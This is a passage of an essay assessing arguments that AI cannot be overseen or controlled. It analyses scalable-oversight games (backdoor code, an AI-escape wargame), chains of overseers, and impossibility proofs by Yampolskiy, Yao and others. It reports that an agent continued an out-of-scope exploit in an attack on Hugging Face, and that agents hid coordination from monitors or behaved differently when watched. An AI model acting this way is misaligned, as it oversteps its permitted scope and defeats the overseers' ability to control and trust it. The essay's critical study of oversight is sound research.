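| Mafia | As five villagers, identify and vote out one hidden killer | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault planted in a program that still passes its tests | Opponent | 10.0% |
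| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping over five rounds of a simulation | Overseer | 9.4% |

The researchers measured skill with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the overseer's score is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same score as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues gave each model two scores in each game, one as overseer and one as opponent, fitted to the win rates between all pairs of models. They then compared these scores with the models' general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. The 400-point gap in the table is a gap in general ability.

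The figure for debate, 51.7%, is much higher than the others but hardly better than chance, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. The result for planted faults is less bleak than it looks. More capable models planted more faults that worked, but the overseer was no less likely to notice a working fault when a more capable model had written it.

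These success rates already account for chains of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. For example, suppose an overseer in some game has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's score in either role. If the target is 400 points more able than the first overseer, direct oversight is an even match and succeeds 50% of the time. With one model halfway between them, the overseer has a 200-point advantage at each of two steps and wins each 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. With three steps the figure falls to 56%, because having another step to win outweighs the better odds at each one.

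Without the initial advantage, a chain lowers the success rate from 9% with direct oversight to 6% with two steps. A chain therefore helps when the task already favours the overseer, which gives designers a reason to look for such tasks.

The model relies on strong assumptions. It multiplies the probabilities as if the steps were independent, but an overseer that misses a deception may pass on an AI model that deceives the next overseer too. It also assumes that skill at the games keeps rising in a straight line. The 14 AI models tested cover only 274 points of general ability, so a gap of 400 is an extrapolation. The researchers ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, on AI models far weaker than today's, and told them to deceive instead of training them to. Many of the planted faults would have been obvious to a person. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for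 any real system. Because they come from experiments with particular AI models and games, they are evidence of a practical limit and cannot establish a logical one.

The model shows why a decent success rate may not be enough. If losing control once is permanent, and each new generation of AI needs a new chain that has a 90% chance of working, the chance of still having control falls below half after seven generations.

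### Who verifies the verifier?

A chain of overseers raises the old question of who checks the last one. Yampolskiy argues that we can trust a proof only as much as we trust whatever verified it, and that each verifier needs another verifier, without end. In practice, the chain usually stops at a person whose thinking nobody can verify. Yampolskiy then reasons that since an AI system can serve as a verifier, and verifiers cannot be verified, AI cannot be verified either.

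The regress of checkers rules out certainty, but it does so for arithmetic and bridge-building too, so it gives no special reason to think that AI is beyond oversight. Yampolskiy also concedes that probabilistic methods should provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", which makes the question one of cost. A second proof checker, for example, adds some assurance. Its faults may not be independent of the first one's, but checkers written separately should share fewer faults than two copies of one program.

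In the June 2026 preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita tries to turn the regress into a theorem. The paper considers systems that rewrite themselves by a fixed rule. A program is stable in this sense if rewriting it doesn't change whether it is safe. Under some conditions on the rule, stability depends only on what the program computes, and some but not all programs are stable. Rice's theorem then applies, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is stable.

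The preprint then describes a tower in which each AI system supervises the one below. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks will miss some behaviour, while one strong enough to miss nothing must be Turing-complete. Gumbau Mezquita infers that such a supervisor is as hard to certify as the system below it. Adding another supervisor on top raises the same problem, so the top system in any finite tower remains uncertified.

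This argument doesn't apply to a small proof checker, because the theorem assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself. The preprint argues that supervisors need to be Turing-complete, but it gives no comparable reason why they need to rewrite themselves. The Lean kernel, for example, does not rewrite itself while it checks proofs. People can read it, test it, write a second implementation and keep using the original unchanged. It also doesn't have to predict what the AI system will do, since the system supplies the proof.

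The argument also wrongly assumes that if we can't verify every program, we can't verify any. The tower needs a guarantee only about the particular supervisors in it, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that one of them is stable.

Conservative checkers pose a different problem for the argument. The preprint models a weak supervisor as one that sees a system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs, and such a supervisor can miss what happens on other inputs. But the eBPF verifier reads the code and tracks the possible values of each variable, so a single approval can cover inputs that nobody has tried. It also refuses some safe programs, and Gumbau Mezquita holds that a scheme that rejects correct behaviour gives no ground for trust. Refusing safe programs makes the verifier less useful, but safety depends on whether its approvals are right.

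The preprint agrees with much of this. It says that a single fixed, finite system is decidable, though deciding it may take an infeasible amount of computation, and that proof-carrying code keeps the verifier fast but makes it refuse some safe actions. It also describes handling self-modification by halting the system after each change until somebody has checked the new version. If the agent changes itself after every hour of work and each check takes 45 minutes, it is idle about 43% of the time. Letting it run during the check saves that time but leaves an unchecked version in charge of the payment records for 45 minutes.

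The regress is more serious when the supervisor is a language model. Nobody can check such a model by reading through it, as one might a proof checker, and its developer may replace it every few months. The firm then has to measure how often the model fails, for example by planting known faults for it to find, and measure again after each replacement.

### A race between output and review

Even a reliable tool may not keep up if AI systems produce work faster and faster. Suppose output doubles every d months and the human time needed per item halves every h months. After t months the total review workload is

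starting workload × 2^(t/d − t/h)

The workload shrinks if h is smaller than d, stays the same if they are equal, and grows if h is larger. The table is based on a starting point of 100 hours of review a week and an assumption that output doubles every six months, making it 16 times as large after two years.

| Time per item halves every | Hours per week after two years | The practical limit |
|---|---|---|
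| 4 months | 25 | Eases |
| 6 months | 100 | Holds |
| 12 months | 400 | Worsens |
| Never | 1,600 | Worsens fast |

Hiring more reviewers helps in the same way as speeding up reviews, but at the software company He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers did not keep up with the number of pull requests.

A single improvement, however large, only offsets growth in the workload temporarily. Suppose a review takes 30 minutes, and a new tool takes over everything except the five minutes a person needs to decide whether the formal statement matches what the firm meant. The workload falls to a sixth. If output keeps doubling every six months, the workload returns to its old level after about 15 months, and the tool can't reduce it again because only the person's five minutes per review remain.

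Machine-checked proof can avoid this if many items share one statement. The firm could write one rule, that the payment software must never connect to an outside server, and have a program check every later change against it. Human time per change then falls towards zero as the number of changes grows. The saving is smaller for the 722 manuscripts, because different theorems need different statements and somebody has to read each one. Changes that add new features are in between, since the old rules still apply but may not cover what is new.

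Reviewers' hours are also an incomplete measure of whether oversight is keeping up with the volume of changes. Suppose 1% of changes are harmful and the tool catches 90% of those. With 1,000 changes a week, one harmful change gets through. With 16,000 a week, 16 get through, even if the reviewers are no busier. To keep the number at one, the tool would have to catch about 99.4% of harmful changes.

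## Which kind of limit the best-known arguments rely on

The regress of verifiers is part of Yampolskiy's larger argument that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". He writes that the best we can hope for is safer AI that is still not 100% safe, which he considers insufficient when humanity's existence is at stake. Theorems can support the claim that AI cannot be 100% safe, but whether a lower level of safety is sufficient depends on how much risk remains and how much people should accept.

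### Whether anything short of 100% is safe enough

Yampolskiy focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe. He illustrates four types of control with a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car stops as soon as the passenger tells it to, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at the gym without being told to, because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

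His proof against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!", which an AI cannot carry out because obeying it would mean disobeying it. The proof works if control means carrying out every order that anyone can phrase, but in that sense nobody controls a soldier or a taxi driver either. A car that stops whenever the passenger says "stop" is under control in the sense an overseer needs, and its makers can leave contradictory orders off the list of commands it accepts. The limit is logical, but it hardly restricts what an overseer can do.

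The argument against delegated control is that an AI which acts on its own view of our good is in charge instead of us. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show that the result is harmful, and Yampolskiy says that losing control need not mean existential risk. He gives no separate proof for implicit or aligned control. He describes them as compromises between control and safety, and accepts that a system at some equilibrium point "can still be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk".

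Yampolskiy also draws on control theory, citing the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Roughly, the law says that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot regulate a superintelligence, because they cannot model it and its options are nearly endless. But the law applies only where different disturbances need different responses. If the coding agent can attempt a thousand kinds of fraudulent payment, refusing to send any payment stops them all. An overseer needs a far wider range of responses to guide the agent to the best possible investment than to keep it out of the bank account.

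Yampolskiy quotes a "theorem" that somebody could extract a verified AI program, strip out its safety features and distribute the result so widely that nobody can recall it. This assumes that the attacker can get access to the program, so the limit is practical and better security could lift it.

The expert opinions Yampolskiy collects point in both directions. Baumann puts the chance of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at 80% after taking other people's doubts into account. Another writer gives humanity about a 1% chance of solving a more demanding version of the problem within 20 years. Yampolskiy notes that neither camp offers proofs, yet he later counts expert judgement and past AI failures towards "a strong case for the impossibility of complete control". Such judgements and failures are evidence that the problem is difficult, but they cannot show that every future method will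 fail.

Yampolskiy's argument still needs a step from "not 100% safe" to "not safe enough". He writes that, with respect to existential impacts, "there is no such thing as partial safety". However, the risk can vary widely between futures that are not 100% safe. If the risk of a catastrophe were 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century would be about 37%, and a catastrophe would be practically certain in the long run. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk over all time would be less than 2%. To show that no achievable level of safety is enough, Yampolskiy would need a lower bound on the remaining risk, which his impossibility results don't provide.

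*Bounded Alignment* (2025) agrees that nobody can anticipate every situation a general AI system might encounter, but concludes that perfect safety was a mistaken goal. Yampolskiy is right that a small risk may still be unacceptable, since a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Developers cannot offer certainty, so they owe the public an estimate of the remaining risk and a reason to accept it.

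### Five barriers and their definitions

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes the stronger claim that AI alignment through machine learning is a logical contradiction. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for good behaviour. But to teach a model those rules safely, Yao argues, they would need examples that cover every case, and they could produce those examples only if they already had the list.

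The weak premise is that the examples have to cover every case. People can often recognise instances of a rule they can't write down. An editor can sort a thousand emails into rude and polite without defining rudeness, and a model trained on those labels can classify new emails. It will make mistakes, so the paradox does count against certainty. But some important safety rules, such as a ban on contacting outside servers, are easy to write down, and a program outside the model can enforce them.

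Yao then offers five mathematical barriers, described as independent and as forming "an airtight case".

**Geometry.** Yao claims that safe networks have zero volume in the space of possible parameters, so training will never find one. Yao counts a network as safe if the boundary between its safe and unsafe outputs stays at least a distance ε from every input, and treats this margin as a continuous function of the parameters. But if ε is 0.1 and a network has a margin of 0.2, continuity means that small enough changes to its parameters leave it safe. The network is therefore surrounded by a region of safe networks with nonzero volume.

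A tiny network is enough to check this. It computes b + max(0, wx) for inputs x between −1 and 1, and is unsafe if the output reaches 1. If w is between −0.5 and 0.5 and b is between 0 and 0.4, the output never exceeds 0.9. These safe networks fill a rectangle of area 0.4 in the plane of w and b values.

Yao's own simulation also counts against the claim. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) met a safety threshold of 1%. Yao presents the figure as support because safe policies were rare, but a random sample would almost surely never hit a set of zero volume.

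Another theorem is meant to extend the impossibility results from perfect safety to small error rates. Its proof wrongly assumes that every policy with an error of at most 1% also has an error of at most 0.1%, when only the converse is true. Lean's kernel would have rejected this step, but Yao reports that a formal verification in Lean was still in progress.

The companion result, that training almost never reaches the safe set, relies on the axioms that this set is thin and that training paths avoid thin sets, which leaves little to prove. Training also has a direction, so it can reach a thin set, just as a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom even though the bottom is a single point.

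**Computation.** The core of this argument is sound. Yao turns a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables into a policy that is unsafe exactly where the formula is false, so the policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true in all 2^m cases. Checking that is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems where every "no" answer has a short proof. No method can check all such policies quickly unless P equals NP.

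Yao says that the barrier also covers the error rates people would demand in practice, such as one in a billion. But the proof covers only tolerances below 2^−m, where m is the number of variables, because a faulty formula may fail in just one of its 2^m cases. One in a billion is below 2^−m only if there are at most 29 variables, and therefore at most about 537 million cases. A computer testing a million cases a second can check them all in nine minutes. With more variables, the proof does not apply at that tolerance, and random testing can estimate the failure rate, though it takes about three billion tests.

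Yao reasonably replies that an average failure rate means little if a capable system or an attacker searches for the inputs that fail. A single bad case in 2^100 could then matter. But finding that case may be as hard for the attacker as for the overseer, unless the attacker planted it.

Yao describes a policy with a planted fault whose trigger depends on a secret key. According to the paper, finding an input that sets off the trigger takes exponential effort. But the trigger as constructed fires on about half of all inputs, so twenty random inputs would all fail to set it off only about once in a million tries.

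**Statistics.** A system that learns only from real events needs to see on the order of a million independent cases to learn about a disaster that happens once in a million. This limit is practical, because an AI system could also learn from simulated disasters, as pilots do when they practise for engine fires, as far as the simulation resembles the real thing. A second statistical theorem assumes that the set of safe policies has probability zero. Yao justifies that assumption partly by the geometric results, so the statistical and geometric barriers are not independent.

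Yao's argument relies on a limit on information. Yao argues that the rules of safe behaviour are too numerous to fit into any feasible network, but gives no figure for the size of the rules or the capacity of the network. Rules totalling 100 million words would take up about 600 million bytes. A network with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each occupies 16 billion bytes, and it could also look the rules up.

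A related theorem relies on counting functions. There are 2^1,024 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the numbers from 0 to 1,023. If only one of them is safe, a random choice has about one chance in 10^308 of being right. But only one of these functions correctly identifies the prime numbers, too, and a beginner can program it. Yao's example of the one safe function always outputs zero. The program for that is about as short as a program can be, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety is too complicated to store.

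**Training dynamics.** For the last barrier, Yao argues that training for capability and training for safety generally push the parameters in opposite directions, because capability rewards broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions. This may be true of some models, and researchers could measure it, but Yao only sketches an argument.

The computational barrier therefore holds for perfect safety, and the statistical one holds for learning from real disasters alone. The other three do not follow from the definitions. The paper does support the claim that, unless P equals NP, no fast procedure can verify perfect safety for every sufficiently expressive policy. Yao is more cautious in the discussion section than in the abstract, calling the results "not a declaration of impossibility". Yao leaves developers the options of limiting capability until verification works, accepting risk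 that nobody can rule out, or finding ways to make systems safe by construction.

### From unpredictable to impossible to steer

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, by Alberto Hernández-Espinosa, Hector Zenil and two colleagues, likewise claims a mathematical proof that misalignment is inevitable. The proof is in *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues. They construct an agent that simulates a Turing machine. The agent keeps changing its answers while the machine runs and settles on one if the machine stops. Anyone who could always tell whether such agents will settle could solve the halting problem.

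Alfonseca and colleagues used the same device for harm, and it works for agents built this way. The supplement then extends the result to "any LLM AI agent", which fails because a particular agent may contain no such simulation. It adds that steering an agent is impossible by the same proof, but this also fails, because steering doesn't require prediction. With a step limit like the one Melo and colleagues propose, an operator could cut the agent off and repeat its last answer from then on, without knowing whether the simulated machine ever stops.

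The article also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system leaves some true statements unprovable if it can express ordinary arithmetic and a machine can list its axioms. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that an AI system facing such a statement has to fall back on heuristics or outside data, which makes it unpredictable. But an agent that cannot prove something can report that it doesn't know. They concede that systems limited to Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, are predictable, but argue that such systems are too weak for general intelligence. That may be true of the AI, but the overseer's rule can still be simple enough for Presburger arithmetic, since a rule such as "Today's payments must total less than $10,000" needs only addition and comparison.

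Gumbau Mezquita draws a more exact conclusion from Gödel, that any formal framework adequate to describe a Turing-complete AI leaves some true safety properties unprovable. This does not rule out a conservative checker, which rejects systems whose safety properties it cannot prove.

After ruling out perfect alignment, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose "managed misalignment", in which many AI agents with different aims keep one another in check. They point out that if the agents' objectives are "orthogonal", which here has to mean that the agents fail independently, the probability that all of them turn harmful falls exponentially with the number of agents. With five agents that each have a 10% chance of turning harmful, the probability that all five do is one in 100,000. But the probability that at least one does is 41%, and it rises with every agent added. Diversity therefore helps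 when harm requires agreement, as when all five must approve a payment, but makes things worse when any one agent can cause harm alone, such as by leaking customer records. It is also doubtful that models trained on much the same text fail independently.

The team tested the idea with ten ethical debates, run in two configurations that produced 1,029 comments. In one, commercial models such as ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet debated with a human who tried to provoke them. In the other, open models debated with two other models instructed to be subversive. The open models changed their positions more often and spread over more than 12 clusters of ideas, while the commercial models kept to a small, stable number. The team interprets this as resilience.

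Both the debaters and the provocateurs differed between the configurations, so the experiment cannot show which caused the difference in results. It also didn't measure whether diversity prevented any harm. An agent that is easily persuaded to change its opinion may be just as easily persuaded to reveal a password. The article warns that the divergence risks misalignment if nobody controls it. The mathematics still supports the familiar, weaker conclusion that no single method can predict the long-run behaviour of every possible agent.

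### Machines whose parts need conditions people cannot survive

Remmelt Ellen and the systems theorist Forrest Landry argue that even an AI with good values would destroy humanity in the long run, through a mechanism they call substrate-needs convergence. People need different conditions from computer chips, which take very high temperatures and toxic chemicals to make and run best in cold, dry conditions with little oxygen.

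The argument concerns self-sufficient machinery, which maintains and reproduces its own parts without human help. Parts vary, and some happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help parts like them persist. Those parts become more common, as useful mutations do in animals, without anyone intending it. Over time the machinery would change the planet to suit its parts. Ellen and Landry say that no control system, including the AI itself, can prevent this. Selection acts through every physical effect the parts have, but a control system has to detect, model and correct each effect with limited sensors and computing power.

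The argument depends on this last comparison, which is not a theorem. A controller with limited sensors can still hold a particular condition steady, as a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without tracking each air molecule. Whether correction can keep up with selection depends on their rates. Suppose harmful parts reproduce 5% faster per generation than harmless ones. If inspections remove 10% of the harmful parts in each generation, the ratio of harmful to harmless parts is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, so it shrinks. If inspections remove only 2%, the ratio grows by 2.9% per generation and doubles about every 24 generations.

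Engineers often rely on redundant safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Ellen replies that these work for aircraft software, where conditions are stable and the engineers know what to protect, but that learning machinery keeps changing in ways its original safeguards were not designed to handle. This is a reasonable worry, and the removal rate in the example might therefore fall over time. But it is a prediction about future machines, and whether it is true depends on how well they can check their own changes.

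Although Ellen and Landry present their limit on control as fundamental, their argument relies on the physical needs of today's kind of hardware and on a comparison of rates that no one has measured. It also assumes that the machinery is self-sufficient. If chip factories cannot run without people, or cannot change their products without approval, people can interrupt the process. The argument still gives a good reason not to build machinery that reproduces and redesigns itself unsupervised, because good initial values alone would not guarantee safety after many generations.

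### General guarantees and today's monitors

Großmann accepts more exceptions than the other authors. His conclusion that alignment is "neither solvable nor sufficient" sounds as absolute as theirs, but by "not solvable" he means that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions. He explicitly allows that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. Yao claims a logical contradiction, but Großmann cites the same work only as identifying settings in which verification is coNP-complete.

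Großmann uses the theorems to support his claim about general guarantees, but he relies largely on experiments for his claim that monitoring cannot fill the gap. In one experiment he cites, classifiers meant to detect malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input did little better than chance against attacks that manipulated the context. In others, monitoring became less reliable when agents knew they were being watched, and agents learned to hide their coordination in ordinary-looking messages. He also cites a study in which models trained on texts describing safety evaluations refused harmful prompts more often on benchmarks, which suggests that awareness of testing can make a model look safer than it is.

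These are practical limits of particular monitors. A better classifier might catch the attacks on context, and the experiments cannot rule that out. But a firm that has to decide today whether to trust its monitor should probably care more about these experiments than about any theorem, because they concern tools like the ones it would use.

Großmann agrees that approximate alignment is good enough for many applications, but points out that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in ten million uses will fail 100 times a day if people use it a billion times a day. That rate is tolerable for wrong restaurant recommendations but not for leaked medical records. His argument therefore depends on how much harm each failure does and whether failures spread to other systems.

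The claim that alignment is not sufficient concerns what happens when systems interact. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope but continued, partly because its peers were doing it. Individually harmless answers can also combine into harmful information. An overseer who approves each agent separately would miss both problems, but could look for them by monitoring the group. Großmann replies that the same difficulty arises again when the group interacts with people and institutions. That reply is a good argument for continued oversight, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that oversight is impossible.

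One proposal Großmann discusses, Guaranteed Safe AI, would combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to obtain quantitative guarantees. He objects that such a guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. That may be acceptable for payment software, which deals mostly with accounts and servers, but it is much less promising for an AI that advises a government. His evidence supports the conclusion that overseers can obtain guarantees for restricted tasks but otherwise have to keep checking after deployment.

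### Too fast or too profitable to oversee

Yampolskiy also argues from machine speed. He argues that people could not keep up with AI by merging with it, as some hope, because the human brain stays as it is while AI improves, so the human part becomes "nothing but a bottleneck". He expects the combined system to drop the person eventually, because she would be too slow and have nothing of value to add.

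The human part does become the bottleneck as the machine gets faster. If a project needs 99 hours of machine work and one hour of human approval, making the machine 1,000 times faster cuts the total to about 1.1 hours, 91% of which is the approval. Removing the approval would then make the project about 11 times as fast, whereas with the slow machine it would have saved only 1% of the time.

Even with her approval, the project now finishes 91 times faster than before. Human speed is a physical limit, but no physical law requires the firm to make the project another 11 times faster by removing her. The argument assumes that a system must run as fast as its fastest part. It also assumes that approval is worth nothing once the machine is more intelligent, although the person may be there because the money is hers. The temptation to remove people does still grow as machines get faster.

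Economic pressure might lead firms to give in to the temptation. Großmann mentions that competition may favour behaviour that improves performance at the expense of alignment. Yampolskiy quotes a fuller version of this argument from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, who murdered three people. Kaczynski predicts that people will hand over more and more decisions because machines make better ones. He expects that the decisions needed to keep society running will eventually be too complex for humans, and that people will depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

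No single person can stop the process, which makes the argument sound structural, but rules can change the incentives it depends on. Suppose a firm saves $2 million a year by dropping human oversight. If its competitors all do so, it is under pressure to follow. If a regulator catches 30% of offenders each year and fines each one $10 million, the expected fine is $3 million, and dropping oversight no longer pays. Competition is therefore a practical limit, as with the trading pauses, even if such a rule is hard to agree on.

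Dependence is harder to reverse than competition, because a society that has forgotten how to run its power grid cannot relearn it quickly. That is a reason to keep practising manual procedures, but it doesn't show that dependence is inevitable.

### The arguments side by side

| Argument | Ground claimed | Ground relied on | What would lift the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy: AI cannot be 100% safe, so it cannot be safe enough | Logical | Logical for certainty, and a judgement about acceptable risk for the rest | Nothing for certainty; for the rest, evidence that the remaining risk is low enough |
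| Yao: safe AI through machine learning is a contradiction | Logical | A worst-case theorem about perfect safety, a practical limit on data, and three unproved claims | Designs that are easy to verify; realistic simulations of disasters |
| Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues: nobody can fully control AI agents | Logical | Undecidability for agents in general | A particular design with enforced limits on steps and actions |
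| Ellen and Landry: the needs of machine parts defeat control | Logical and physical | Physical needs of hardware, and an unmeasured race between selection and correction | Machinery that cannot reproduce or redesign itself without people |
| Großmann: nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use | Logical, with experimental support | Worst-case theorems, and practical weaknesses of current monitors | Restricted tasks; better monitors, with continued checking |
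| Machine speed: the human part drops out | Physical | A choice to run at the machine's pace | Delays, with human approval for the decisions that matter most |
| Economic pressure: competition and dependence end oversight | Structural | Practical | Enforced rules for all competitors; practice in working without AI |
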